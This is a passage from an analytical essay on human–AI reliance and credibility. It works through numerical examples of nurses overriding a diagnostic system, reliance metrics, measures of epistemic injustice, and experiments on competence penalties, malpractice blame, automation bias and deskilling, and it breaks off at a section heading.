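Now suppose the nurse overrides the system in 80 of the disagreements and is right in 40 of them. The correct overrides remove 40 errors and the wrong ones add 40, so the total is still 100. However, her judgement now decides 80 cases instead of none, and the number of cases in which she is right but the system's answer is used falls from 80 to 40. A hospital with these figures could not use its error rate to justify banning overrides.

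These two arrangements come close to the equal-error comparison that separates epistemic harm from error, but the errors fall on different patients. The nurse's intervention gives forty patients a correct decision they would otherwise have missed, and forty others a wrong one. A patient in the second group could ask why she should have had authority when it led to a wrong decision for him. The best answer is probably that before anyone could know which group he would be in, his risk of a wrong decision was 10% under either rule.

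A nurse who breaks even, by being right in half of her overrides, must already have some ability to spot the system's mistakes. If she picked 80 disagreements at random to override, she would be right in only about 25 of them, and the total would rise to about 131 errors. If she is better at spotting mistakes and is right in 70 of 120 overrides, the errors fall to 80, fewer than either she or the system would make alone.

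The break-even point is one half only if all errors are equally bad. If missing an infection does four times as much harm as a false alarm, cancelling an alert is worthwhile only when the nurse is more than 80% likely to be right.

If the system's accuracy improves to 98%, it and the nurse disagree in 212 cases, and the system is right in 196 of them. Always following it produces 20 errors, and perfect overrides would remove only 16 of those. If she still settled 80 cases, at least 64 of her overrides would be wrong and the total would be at least 68 errors. She could make at most 32 overrides without adding errors, and half of them would have to be right. When the system was 90% accurate, the limit was 160. Her own accuracy has not changed, but anyone who argues for letting her settle 80 cases now has to accept at least 48 extra errors per thousand patients.

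The assumption of independent errors also matters a great deal. If the accuracies stay at 80% for the nurse and 90% for the system, but she gets every case wrong that the system gets wrong, they disagree in 100 cases and she is wrong in all of them. Accuracy then gives no reason to let her override the system. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree in 300 cases and she is right in 100. A hospital therefore can't work out how often its nurses' objections are right from the accuracy of its nurses and software alone. Real errors are probably correlated fairly often, for example when a model has learned from records that already contain the staff's suspicions.

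### How much belief an objection deserves

A hearer's trust is calibrated if, whenever she gives answers a probability *p* of being right, a share *p* of them are right. Before a manager knows what the nurse or the system has said about a patient, her trust is calibrated if she gives the nurse an 80% chance of being right and the system a 90% chance.

When the nurse and the system disagree, the manager cannot keep both figures, because only one of the two can be right. The nurse is right in 80 of the 260 disagreements, so her answer deserves 31% trust and the system's deserves 69%. Against the 98% system, her answer deserves less than 8%. A manager who usually believes her, but stops when the system disagrees, may therefore be giving her the credibility she deserves.

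Calibration is a weak standard, though. A manager who gives 31% to every one of the nurse's objections is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones are good. Of the 120 overrides discussed earlier, 70 were right. If these 120 were the cases in which she could point to a physical sign, like the dialysis catheter that Adam Hart found, then objections of this kind deserve 58%, and the other 140, of which only 10 were right, deserve 7%. A manager who asks for her reasons can use these two figures, stay calibrated and make fewer mistakes. A manager who sticks to 31% trusts her nearly 28 points too little when she has a sign to point to and nearly 24 points too much when she doesn't, but is still calibrated because these errors average to zero over all 260 cases.

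This partly quantifies the claim to be heard. Listening to the nurse doesn't have to raise the average credibility she receives, but it lets the hearer give each of her statements the credibility it deserves.

### Scoring how people use advice

People's answers about whether they trust a system reveal only a little about how they use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, accounting for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. Most researchers studying whether people rely on a system appropriately therefore observe what people do.

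Experiments differ in what they count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used what it calls the traditional view, which measures how often people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. The nurse with 80 overrides would score well on following correct advice, since her final answer matches the system's in 860 of the 900 cases it gets right. But in 720 of those cases she had reached the same answer herself, so her score is high mainly because she and the system are both usually right.

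Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that avoid this problem, and another ten of the 22 experiments use them. A person answers first, then sees the advice, and then answers again. The researcher sets aside every case in which the first answer and the advice agreed, because nobody can tell from such a case whom the person relied on. The rest yield two ratios:

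- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person switched to the advice.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the person kept her answer.

For the nurse with 80 overrides, relative AI reliance is 140 out of 180, or 78%, and relative self-reliance is 40 out of 80, or 50%. A ban on overrides would change these rates to 100% and 0%.

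Recording the first answer also separates errors in which someone abandoned a correct answer because of the advice from errors she would have made anyway. Schemmer and colleagues think the difference is a major one ethically, but the final tally counts both the same way. Under the ban, the nurse's first answer is correct in 80 of the 100 errors, although nobody persuaded her to change it.

The two ratios can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations followed correct advice more often than people who saw explanations based on features of the case. They also abandoned their own correct answers more often than people who saw no explanation. A single score can hide this trade-off, because when most advice is correct, people score better simply by following more of it. *When Modalities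 (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations raised an overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not measurably depend on whether the advice was correct.

Schemmer and colleagues also set a threshold, counting reliance as appropriate if the person with advice does better than both the person alone and the system alone. The nurse with 120 overrides passes because she scores 92% with advice, compared with 80% alone and 90% for the system alone. The nurse with 80 overrides fails, and so does the ban, because both only equal the system's 90%. This definition doesn't distinguish between an arrangement in which she settles 80 cases and one in which she settles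 none. Schemmer and colleagues deliberately defined appropriateness by performance, and they note that one could also discuss it from an ethical perspective.

A person can score low because they rely on the AI too much or too little, or because they rely on it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these causes in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define the reliance level as the probability that the decision-maker follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human's. Their benchmark is the best score that a perfectly rational decision-maker could reach with the same information, choosing one recommendation or the other. The *reliance loss* is how far this rational decision-maker's score drops if she must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did but can pick the cases. The *discrimination loss* is the remaining gap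 between her reduced score and the real person's.

Suppose the patients' files in the worked example contain enough information to tell who is right in every disagreement. The benchmark is then 980 correct answers. The table shows how many correct answers are lost per thousand cases.

| Arrangement | Errors | Nurse prevails when she alone is right | System prevails when it alone is right | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
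|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 100 | 0 of 80 | 180 of 180 | 80 | 0 |
| 80 overrides, 40 right | 100 | 40 of 80 | 140 of 180 | 0 | 80 |
| 120 overrides, 70 right | 80 | 70 of 80 | 130 of 180 | 40 | 20 |

The first two arrangements produce the same number of errors for different reasons. The ban loses 80 correct answers because the nurse can never override the system. In the second arrangement she makes 80 overrides, which is the right number, but half of them are in the wrong cases. Training her to recognise the system's mistakes might help there, but it would not help under the ban because she could not act on what she noticed.

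These figures depend on the generous assumption about the files. If nothing in the files separates the nurse's good objections from her bad ones, the rational decision-maker knows only that the system is right in 69% of disagreements, and so follows it every time. The appropriate reliance level rises from 69% to 100%, and the ban no longer reduces accuracy. How much authority accuracy can justify giving the nurse therefore depends on the available evidence as well as on how good she and the system are.

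The distinction has changed the interpretation of at least one experiment. Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from the American law-school admission test with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and agreed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so advice to be more sceptical in general would have helped little. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it at once, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

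Behavioural scores don't show why a user accepted an output, and calculating them differently would not change that. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, point out that one user may accept a correct output after examining the evidence, and another because the interface encourages her to defer. Both receive full scores, though only the first has exercised much epistemic agency. The scores also come mostly from people with no professional stake in the task. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, such as crowd workers, and that seven only simulated the AI system.

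### Equal error rates, unequal authority

The 1,000 cases can also be divided between two wards, north and south, whose nurses are all 80% accurate and work with the 90% accurate system. Each ward has 500 cases and 130 disagreements, in which the system is right 90 times and the nurses 40 times. The north ward lets its nurses override the system 40 times, and they are right in 20 of those cases. The south ward allows no overrides.

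The north ward's nurses decide 31% of their disagreements with the system, while the south ward's nurses, who are just as good, decide none. An auditor who compares error rates will miss this difference, because each ward makes 50 errors, a rate of 10%. Counting false alarms and missed infections separately may not reveal it either, since good and bad overrides may cancel out within each type. There may be nothing wrong with the patients' outcomes.

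Relative self-reliance is 50% on the north ward and zero on the south, so the reliance measures do detect a difference. But they were designed for people who can choose whether to follow the AI. A researcher who had only the scores might conclude that the south ward's nurses have automation bias and send them for training, when they were only following the rules. An auditor looking for a difference in authority has to record who was allowed to decide as well as what they decided.

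In *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026) make a similar complaint about standard measures of algorithmic fairness, which mostly test whether some rate is equal across groups at one moment. They imagine a professional network that promotes qualified posts by men and women at equal rates. Each promotion attracts readers, which raises the ranking of the author's next post. The network can pass the test in every round while a few people gradually gain most of the authority.

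They propose measuring what happens to people as knowers directly. For any good that matters to a knower, such as credibility or access to shared concepts, let *I*\* be the ideal amount and *I* the actual amount. The deficit is the gap between them:

$$\Delta_I = |I^* - I|$$

For testimonial injustice, the ideal is the speaker's reliability, and the actual amount is the credibility a hearer gives her. Suppose managers, before they know the system's answer, treat a north-ward nurse's answer as 75% likely to be right and a south-ward nurse's as 50% likely. Both nurses are right 80% of the time, so the deficit is 0.05 for the north-ward nurse and 0.30 for the south-ward nurse.

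To summarise how such quantities are spread over many people, Quaresmini and colleagues borrow indices that economists use for incomes. The best known is the Gini index. Draw two people at random, allowing the same person to come up twice, and let $D$ be the average difference between the amounts they have. If $m$ is the mean amount, the index is

$$G = \frac{D}{2m}$$

The Gini index is zero if everyone has the same amount of a good and rises as the good becomes concentrated among fewer people. If each ward has the same number of nurses, the average difference in credibility is 0.125 and the mean credibility is 0.625. The resulting Gini index of 0.10 looks like mild inequality.

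But an auditor could have applied the formula to something other than credibility. The index is about 0.36 for the deficits. It is 0.50 for the number of disagreements each nurse settles, assuming that the north ward's nurses share theirs equally. That is the highest possible value for two groups of equal size when members within each group are treated alike. All three figures describe the same two wards, and a hospital that wanted to look good would publish the one for credibility. Quaresmini and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly chosen measure can obscure the harm it is supposed to detect.

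Equal trust can also differ from the trust people deserve. If the managers stopped trusting the north ward's nurses too, and gave everyone 50%, the Gini index for credibility would fall to zero while the average deficit rose from 0.175 to 0.30. Some of the other indices in the framework are more sensitive to particular parts of the distribution. The Atkinson index, for example, can put extra weight on those who have least, but it would also be zero here because everyone would have the same credibility.

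### The simulation

Quaresmini and colleagues tested their indices on a simulated social network of 100 agents in two equal groups. There were more connections within each group than between them, and initial opinions differed by group. The agents influenced one another's opinions over 50 time steps. In one version, the platform did not change the strength of these influences. In a second, it repeatedly amplified the influence of one group, and in a third, it did the same for a randomly chosen half of the agents.

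Both kinds of amplification made attention more unequal on every index except the dissimilarity index, and random amplification did so more than favouring one group. The dissimilarity index, which measures how far two groups are separated, rose substantially when the platform favoured one group, because attention then followed group membership. Favouring one group also increased the overall spread of opinions, with an Atkinson index of 0.112 against 0.096 when the platform did nothing, but it brought the two groups' opinions closer together.

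The simulation reasonably demonstrates that the indices respond to different things and that an auditor who used only one could be misled, but it reveals very little about credibility. The agents have no defined reliability, there are no correct answers for them to give, and nobody decides whether to believe anyone, so the simulation never applies the formula for testimonial injustice. It cannot show that epistemic harm persists when error rates are equal, because it contains no errors. It is also unclear what inequality in opinions means, because an agent whose opinion is 0.9 does not have more of anything desirable than one whose opinion is 0.3.

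### Reliability in the single case

Applying the deficit formula on a real ward requires knowing how reliable the nurses are. On the south ward there may be no record of this, because nurses who cannot override the system have little reason to write down what they would have done. The hospital could ask them to record an answer before they see the system's, as in the experiments. Someone would still have to find out whether the nurse or the system was right, which is hard when the treatment one of them favoured was never given.

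Small samples make this worse. The north ward's nurses were right in 20 of their 40 overrides, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 65% for their long-run success rate. The ward therefore cannot tell whether its nurses' overrides help patients, hurt them or make no difference. An individual nurse who makes three or four overrides a year could work a whole career without making enough for anyone to tell.

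A person's reliability also depends on which cases are counted. The nurse in the example is right 80% of the time overall, 31% of the time when the system disagrees with her, and 58% of the time when it disagrees and she can point to a physical sign. An auditor who took 80% as the ideal in a disagreement would find a trust deficit of 0.49 in a perfectly calibrated manager. An auditor who took 31% would miss the injustice to a nurse who can point to a physical sign such as a catheter. A narrower description of the case gives a figure closer to what she deserves on this occasion, but leaves fewer past cases to estimate it from. The same problem affects the machine. Karnatak and colleagues note that a source can be reliable on average without being able to recognise the cases in which it is unreliable.

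Because the formula takes the absolute value of the gap, it gives the same result for a deficit and an excess of the same size. A nurse who is right 80% of the time and believed 50% of the time has a gap of 0.30, and so does a consultant who is right 60% of the time and believed 90% of the time. Quaresmini and colleagues define testimonial injustice as credibility below reliability, so an auditor who follows the definition will first check whether the gap is a deficit. They leave a proper treatment of excess to future work, although they think one person's undeserved excess can directly cause another's deficit where attention is scarce.

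Keeping the plus and minus signs solves this problem but allows gaps in opposite directions to cancel out. The manager who gives every objection 31% believes the nurse too little in 120 cases and too much in 140, yet the average signed gap is zero. The average absolute gap is about 0.25. An auditor would do better to report deficits and excesses separately.

We can't tell from these numbers whether a gap wrongs anyone. The south ward's deficit is 0.30 whether the managers are prejudiced against its nurses or have misread a spreadsheet, but only prejudice would make it testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. Quaresmini and colleagues accept this and use the word "injustice" only for systematic deficits structured by identity-based prejudice. A manager can also wrong the nurses without any gap, by giving their objections the correct average credibility of 31% but deleting them unread.

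## Experiments on who is believed, the person or the system

Experimenters can use invented people to vary things that nobody can change on a real ward, such as a nurse's sex or whether there was an alert, and see how this affects whether people believe her. They show everyone the same piece of work, vary what they say about who did it or what an AI system concluded, and ask for a judgement. If the judgements differ, the work can't be the reason.

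### When the system catches an expert's mistake

In *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Draper and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people to play a student planning courses with an academic advisor. The participants were decision subjects who had to take the advice on trust, because the researchers told them not to check the degree requirements themselves.

Each participant went through one of six scripted exchanges. The advisor worked alone, an AI assistant monitored the exchange automatically, or the advisor chose to ask the assistant for a check. In each arrangement, some participants saw the advisor make a scheduling mistake and others did not. Everyone finished with a valid schedule, so the mistake harmed no one. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales.

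| Arrangement | Advisor's expertise, no mistake | Advisor's expertise, mistake | Would use advisor again, no mistake | Would use advisor again, mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor alone | 6.38 | 5.37 | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| AI monitors automatically | 6.01 | 5.45 | 5.93 | 5.32 |
| Advisor asks AI to check | 6.13 | 5.20 | 6.10 | 4.89 |

Whether participants saw the advisor make a mistake accounted for about 13% of the variation in expertise ratings and 15% of the variation in willingness to return. Seeing a mistake also lowered ratings of the advisor's integrity and benevolence, though by less. The lower expertise ratings are easy to justify, because an advisor who gets a schedule wrong is probably less reliable than one who doesn't. It is harder to justify seeing an advisor as less honest or fair because of a scheduling mistake.

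Participants who saw an AI assistant also rated it. They trusted it about equally whether it had caught a mistake or approved a correct schedule, so it gained no credibility for the correction, even though the advisor lost credibility for the mistake. Trust in the two as a team fell on two of three questions. Kim and colleagues infer that people still hold the human responsible when a machine shares the work, which would place an extra burden on experts. That may be true, but the questionnaires measured trust and did not measure blame. Alternatively, participants may have already expected software to get a timetable right, and so learned little from watching it do so.

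It made no significant difference whether the assistant intervened automatically or at the advisor's request. A Bayesian analysis of the ratings favoured leaving this factor out by between 3.7 and 6.7 to one, which is moderate evidence that it had no effect. Tests for an interaction found no reliable evidence that automatic monitoring reduced the fall in willingness to return, although the table shows a fall of 0.61 points with it and 1.97 without any AI.

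An earlier version of the paper, with 77 participants, suggested that experts who ask an AI system for a check may look less expert, and it encouraged designers to use automatic monitoring. In that sample, an advisor who missed a mistake and then consulted the assistant scored 4.99 for expertise, significantly below the 6.36 of an advisor who worked alone without error. An advisor whose mistake the assistant flagged automatically scored 5.58, which was not significantly below any other advisor's score. However, the difference between 4.99 and 5.58 was not significant, and in the later version's larger sample the two scores were 5.20 and 5.45. The earlier version had only about 15 people in each condition, so the later results are safer to rely on.

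The experiment has other limits. Little was at stake, and each participant met the advisor only once. The AI assistant was never wrong, so no participant had to choose between a correct advisor and a mistaken system. If Adam Hart read his patient correctly, he was right and the system was mistaken, and the results do not show whom participants would have believed in a case like his.

### The competence penalty

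The advisor in Kim and colleagues' study lost credibility by making a mistake. People who make no mistake can also lose credibility if others think an AI system helped them.

*Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) describes in detail the best-known evidence, a study of software engineers at a large technology company. The company had installed an AI coding assistant on every engineer's computer. After a year, 43% of the men and 31% of the women had tried it. To find out whether engineers had reason to be wary of using it, the researchers showed 1,026 of them the same piece of Python code and asked how competent its author was. The researchers varied whether they described the author as a man or a woman, and as having used AI or not.

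Reviewers rated the author lower when they thought AI had been involved, giving an average of 6.18 on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.80 when they thought it had not. The drop was 9%, or about 0.31 standard deviations. According to Çıtak, the reviewers rated the quality of the work about the same in both cases, although LeadDev reports the drop as a lower rating of the code.

Some of that drop may be reasonable, because code written with help is weaker evidence of what its author can do alone. Canadian HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’* quotes the researchers explaining the penalty this way, arguing that using technology for a task signals a lack of competence to do it independently. A reviewer who reasons like this has not necessarily given the code's author less credibility than they deserve.

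But the reviewers penalized women more than men for using AI, by 0.83 points compared with 0.41. They also scored women lower when no AI was used. Assuming groups of equal size, the averages imply that men scored about 7.0 unaided and 6.6 with AI, while women scored about 6.6 unaided and 5.8 with AI. The gap between men and women who coded unaided was therefore nearly as large as the penalty for men who used AI.

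The larger penalty for women is less certain than headlines suggest. Çıtak's account includes no test of whether the penalties for men and women differ, but the other statistics allow a rough one. The overall drop of 0.62 points has a standard error of about 0.12, and the standard error of the difference between the two penalties would be twice that, or about 0.25. The observed difference of 0.42 is 1.7 standard errors. If men and women received the same penalty, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 9% of the time. The evidence is much stronger for the general penalty for AI use and the general disadvantage for women.

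The researchers also asked reviewers how much of the work the author had contributed. When AI had helped, reviewers credited men with 40% of the work and women with 35%. A gender gap in perceived competence remained after the researchers controlled for this difference.

Much of the penalty came from reviewers who did not use the assistant. They took off 0.90 points for AI use, while reviewers who did use it imposed no measurable penalty. Men who did not use it were harshest on women who did, taking off 1.79 points. This effect is large, but it comes from one subgroup of reviewers.

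Fortune (2026) reports a second example that is harder to interpret. Zehra Chatoo, founder of the think tank Code For Good Now, used AI to generate two identical résumés, one for Emily Clarke and one for James Clarke, and told the reviewers that AI had helped. They were 22% more likely to question Emily's trustworthiness than James's and twice as likely to doubt her competence. Because every reviewer believed the candidate had used AI, the test cannot separate a penalty for AI use from a more general distrust of women.

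Clinicians also seem to lose credibility when they use AI. In *Peer Perceptions of Clinicians Using Generative AI in Medical Decision-Making* (2025), Yang, Dai and colleagues asked 276 practising clinicians to rate a fictional physician's clinical skill on a seven-point scale. The physician scored 5.93 without AI, 4.99 when she used it to verify her decision, and 3.79 when she used it as her main decision-making tool. Many people would say that a doctor who relies on AI this heavily deserves to lose some credibility. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a more surprising result. Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 1,276 US adults an advertisement for a family doctor, and participants rated the doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if it mentioned AI. They did so even if the doctor used AI only for administration, which is no evidence of poor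 diagnostic skill.

Engineers who expected such a penalty tended to avoid the assistant. In a further survey of 919 engineers, 61% of those who expected almost no penalty used it, compared with 33% of those who strongly expected one. This is only a correlation, and engineers who disliked the assistant may have found reasons to avoid it. Women expected a slightly larger penalty than men, but both averages were below 2 on a seven-point scale, so most engineers were not very worried.

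### What mock jurors think of doctors who disagree

Doctors may look less skilled if they use an AI system, but negligent if they reject its output and the patient comes to harm.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists facing lawsuits over missed findings. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description didn't mention AI. The share was 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the system had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

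A radiologist who gets a warning has more evidence than one who gets none, which could justify the extra blame, but the value of the warning depends on how often such warnings are right. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the system flags 18 of these and 10% of the other scans. It then flags 116 scans, 98 of them wrongly, so a radiologist who dismisses a flag will usually be right. A juror who hears only about the patient who came to harm cannot know this.

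In the version where both the radiologist and the system missed the bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did after learning how often the system's negative results are wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to treat AI as magic that gets everything right, and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

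Blame for overruling an AI system can also depend on how the person used it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, which Penn State says appeared in Nature Health in March 2026, describes an experiment in which 282 people judged a radiologist who overruled a correct AI finding of a brain bleed. The patient then suffered irreversible brain damage. The radiologist made the same error in both versions of the case, but 75% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI result already in view, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it. Participants may have given more credit to an opinion formed independently, or they may just have thought that looking twice is more careful than looking once. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

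An AI system's support for a decision can protect the doctor even when the patient is harmed. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reported an experiment on 2,000 US adults, which *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended. In the scenario, a doctor asks the hospital's AI system about the chemotherapy dose for a patient with ovarian cancer. The system recommends a standard or a nonstandard dose, the doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the patient is harmed in every version. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

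In this scenario, a doctor who rejects a standard recommendation gives a nonstandard dose, so the clearest comparison is between doctors who gave the same treatment. Among 1,202 US adults, doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 when they followed the AI system's advice and 5.03 when they went against it. Doctors who gave a nonstandard dose scored 5.16 and 4.74 respectively. Following the system's advice therefore raised the score by 0.42 points for either treatment, compared with 0.29 points for giving the standard dose instead of a nonstandard one.

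Tacconelli and colleagues also recruited 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts in malpractice cases. The physicians were more lenient overall, but they rated a doctor who gave a nonstandard dose against the system's advice about three-quarters of a point lower than one who gave it on the system's recommendation. For the standard dose, the gap was about a quarter of a point and could easily be due to chance. Among 1,358 German laypeople, the system's support raised ratings by 0.30 points for the standard dose and by almost nothing for the nonstandard one.

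Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice rules need not stop doctors from following AI advice. This is probably right, but the same results are unfavorable to a doctor who disagrees with the AI. The answers date from 2023 and 2024 and concern a single oncology case, so they may not reflect current attitudes or apply to other kinds of medicine.

### How expected blame can make an expert defer

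These judgements give a doctor a reason to defer to the system that has nothing to do with the patient. Suppose that either possible mistake in a case would do equal harm. For the patient, overriding the system is then worthwhile whenever the doctor is more than 50% sure that she is right. But suppose also, using rough figures from the brain-bleed experiments, that she has a 75% chance of losing in court if she wrongly overrides the system and a 50% chance if she wrongly follows it. If she only wants to avoid losing, she should override it only when she is more than 60% sure. At 60%, the risk of losing is the same either way, because overriding carries a risk of 0.4 × 75% = 30% and following carries a risk of 0.6 × 50% = 30%.

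The nurse in the thousand-patient example who was right in 58% of her 120 overrides would fall into this gap. If she faced the same legal risks and wanted to protect herself, she would give up all 120, and total errors would rise from 80 to 100. Anyone who scored her choices would find over-reliance, although she never trusted the system more than its accuracy justified.

This is an inference from what jurors say, and none of the mock-juror experiments measured what doctors do. Doctors may not know how jurors think, and many will put the patient first. Real juries also hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, while these participants read a short description. A doctor who fears a jury has a reason to follow the system's output, but she also has a reason to avoid the system if her colleagues look down on AI use. She might then follow the output without mentioning it, which would make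 it harder to learn how reliable she or the system is.

### What experts do with wrong advice

Earlier research on reliance found that people sometimes trust algorithms too little and sometimes too much. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm had performed better. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that laypeople gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Experienced professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate. The two papers' findings are compatible, because people may trust an algorithm at first and then trust it less after they see it fail.

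Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments, most of them on decisions. People with AI generally did better than people without it, but on average the combination did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the human, and to do worse when it was the AI system. A plausible reason is that someone who knows more than the system can also tell when to ignore it.

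This average is limited evidence about who should have authority, because it does not separate over-reliance from under-reliance. The experiments were also published between 2020 and mid-2023, so they mostly tested systems that are now old.

Researchers have since studied more closely how wrong advice affects clinicians. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly on their own. Their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points with predictions from a standard AI model and fell by about 11 with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

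Training in how to use AI does not reliably prevent this kind of deference. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Half could consult correct chatbot recommendations for six cases. The other half got recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three cases. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 73%. The study compared good advice with partly bad advice, so it does not show whether the second group would have done better with no advice.

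Experts also ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians a set of difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone, working from a prompt the researchers had written, scored about 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. Some physicians may have distrusted GPT-4's correct answers, and others may never have obtained them because they had to write their own prompts.

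Experiments with planted errors can make sensible people look gullible. If a system is right 90% of the time, a doctor with no other information should usually follow it. If researchers then make it wrong in half of the cases without telling her, she will score much worse by following it, even though her trust may be well calibrated to the system she uses at work. The 7% rate that Rosbach and colleagues found among pathologists may be a better guide to everyday practice, though their sample was small.

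The reliance experiments also differ from the studies of engineers and radiologists because they measure how far an expert believes herself when a system disagrees. Nobody else in the experiments has to decide whether to believe her. A nurse could keep her own opinion in every case and score very well for self-reliance, even if her manager always sided with the alert.

### Men, women and machines in the same role

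No published experiment appears to have tested the ranking in Malone and colleagues' example, in which patients trust an AI system more than a female doctor but less than a male one. The study of engineers compared men and women who did or did not use AI, but it did not compare them with the AI system itself.

The closest experiment is probably *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025). Participants worked under a human or AI manager, presented as male or female, who decided which of them received an award. They rated the manager's competence and fairness before and after the decision. Participants who won an award reacted more warmly to male managers, human or AI. Those who did not win judged female managers more harshly, particularly female AI managers. If people carry their stereotypes over to machines, an AI system's rank among human colleagues may depend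 on the name and voice its designers give it. No participant had to choose between a man, a woman and a system without a gender.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could write one recommendation, attribute it to a male doctor, a female doctor or an AI system, and ask each patient whose advice they would follow. They would also need a version with only the two doctors, to see whether adding the AI system draws patients away from the female doctor in particular.

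Even a clear result would not show how much credibility the woman deserved. Craig and Van Effenterre (2024), in *Decoding Gender Bias*, came closer to answering that kind of question because they could compare ratings with an independent measure of skill. They studied 60,000 mock interviews on a platform for software engineers, in which candidates had no AI assistance, and found that women's ratings for code quality and problem solving were 12% of a standard deviation lower than men's. Automated measures of how well the code performed accounted for half of these gaps. The other half is more likely to be undeserved, although an automated test can miss things that a human interviewer notices, such as whether the code is easy to read.

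No comparable benchmark exists for people who use AI. Researchers would have to test what engineers or doctors can do without the system and then check whether colleagues' ratings match. They would also have to repeat the ratings over time, because each of these experiments recorded a judgement of a stranger, usually within minutes, and a manager who works with an engineer for a year has much more evidence. The reviewers who used the coding assistant themselves imposed no measurable penalty, so the penalty may fade as more people use such tools. It could also last if a low first rating keeps an engineer off the project on which she would have proved herself.

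## Studies of skill before and after working with AI

The credibility a nurse or an engineer deserves depends on her skill, which the experiments on credibility treated as fixed. But many skills fade without use. If an AI system does part of her job for years, she may deserve less trust than she did when it arrived, and it's possible that nobody will notice.

### Three reasons for doing worse without the system

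Suppose a hospital's fracture-detection software breaks down for a day, and a radiologist misses more fractures than expected. She may have lost a skill she had before the software came, which is deskilling in the strict sense. If she trained with the software, she may never have acquired the skill. Or she may still have the skill but have done badly because she is used to waiting for a mark on the screen, a habit that a few days of working without the software might correct.

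Each explanation calls for a different test. To detect deskilling, researchers have to test the same people unaided before and after a period of working with AI. To detect a failure to learn, they have to compare people who learned with AI with similar people who learned without it. To rule out a temporary effect of removing the AI, they have to test people again after they have had time to readjust.

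In *Ontological deskilling*, Germenis (2026) summarises the usual explanations of how AI could erode doctors' skills: they practise less, leave mental work to the tool, and move from doing a task to supervising it. He also notes the term "never-skilling", used for trainees who never learn the basics because they start using AI too early.

People who practise less also get less feedback on their own judgement. A radiologist who reads a scan alone commits to an answer, and a biopsy may later show that she was wrong. If the software marks a spot first, she learns from the biopsy whether the mark was right, but little about whether she would have found the spot herself.

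Supervising an AI system can also change how people examine images. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in the British health service. For cancers the AI system missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they read without the system and 39% when they read with it. The study was small and used an unusually large share of AI errors. But the same people read with and without the system, so a lost ability to see these cancers cannot explain the difference.

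### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

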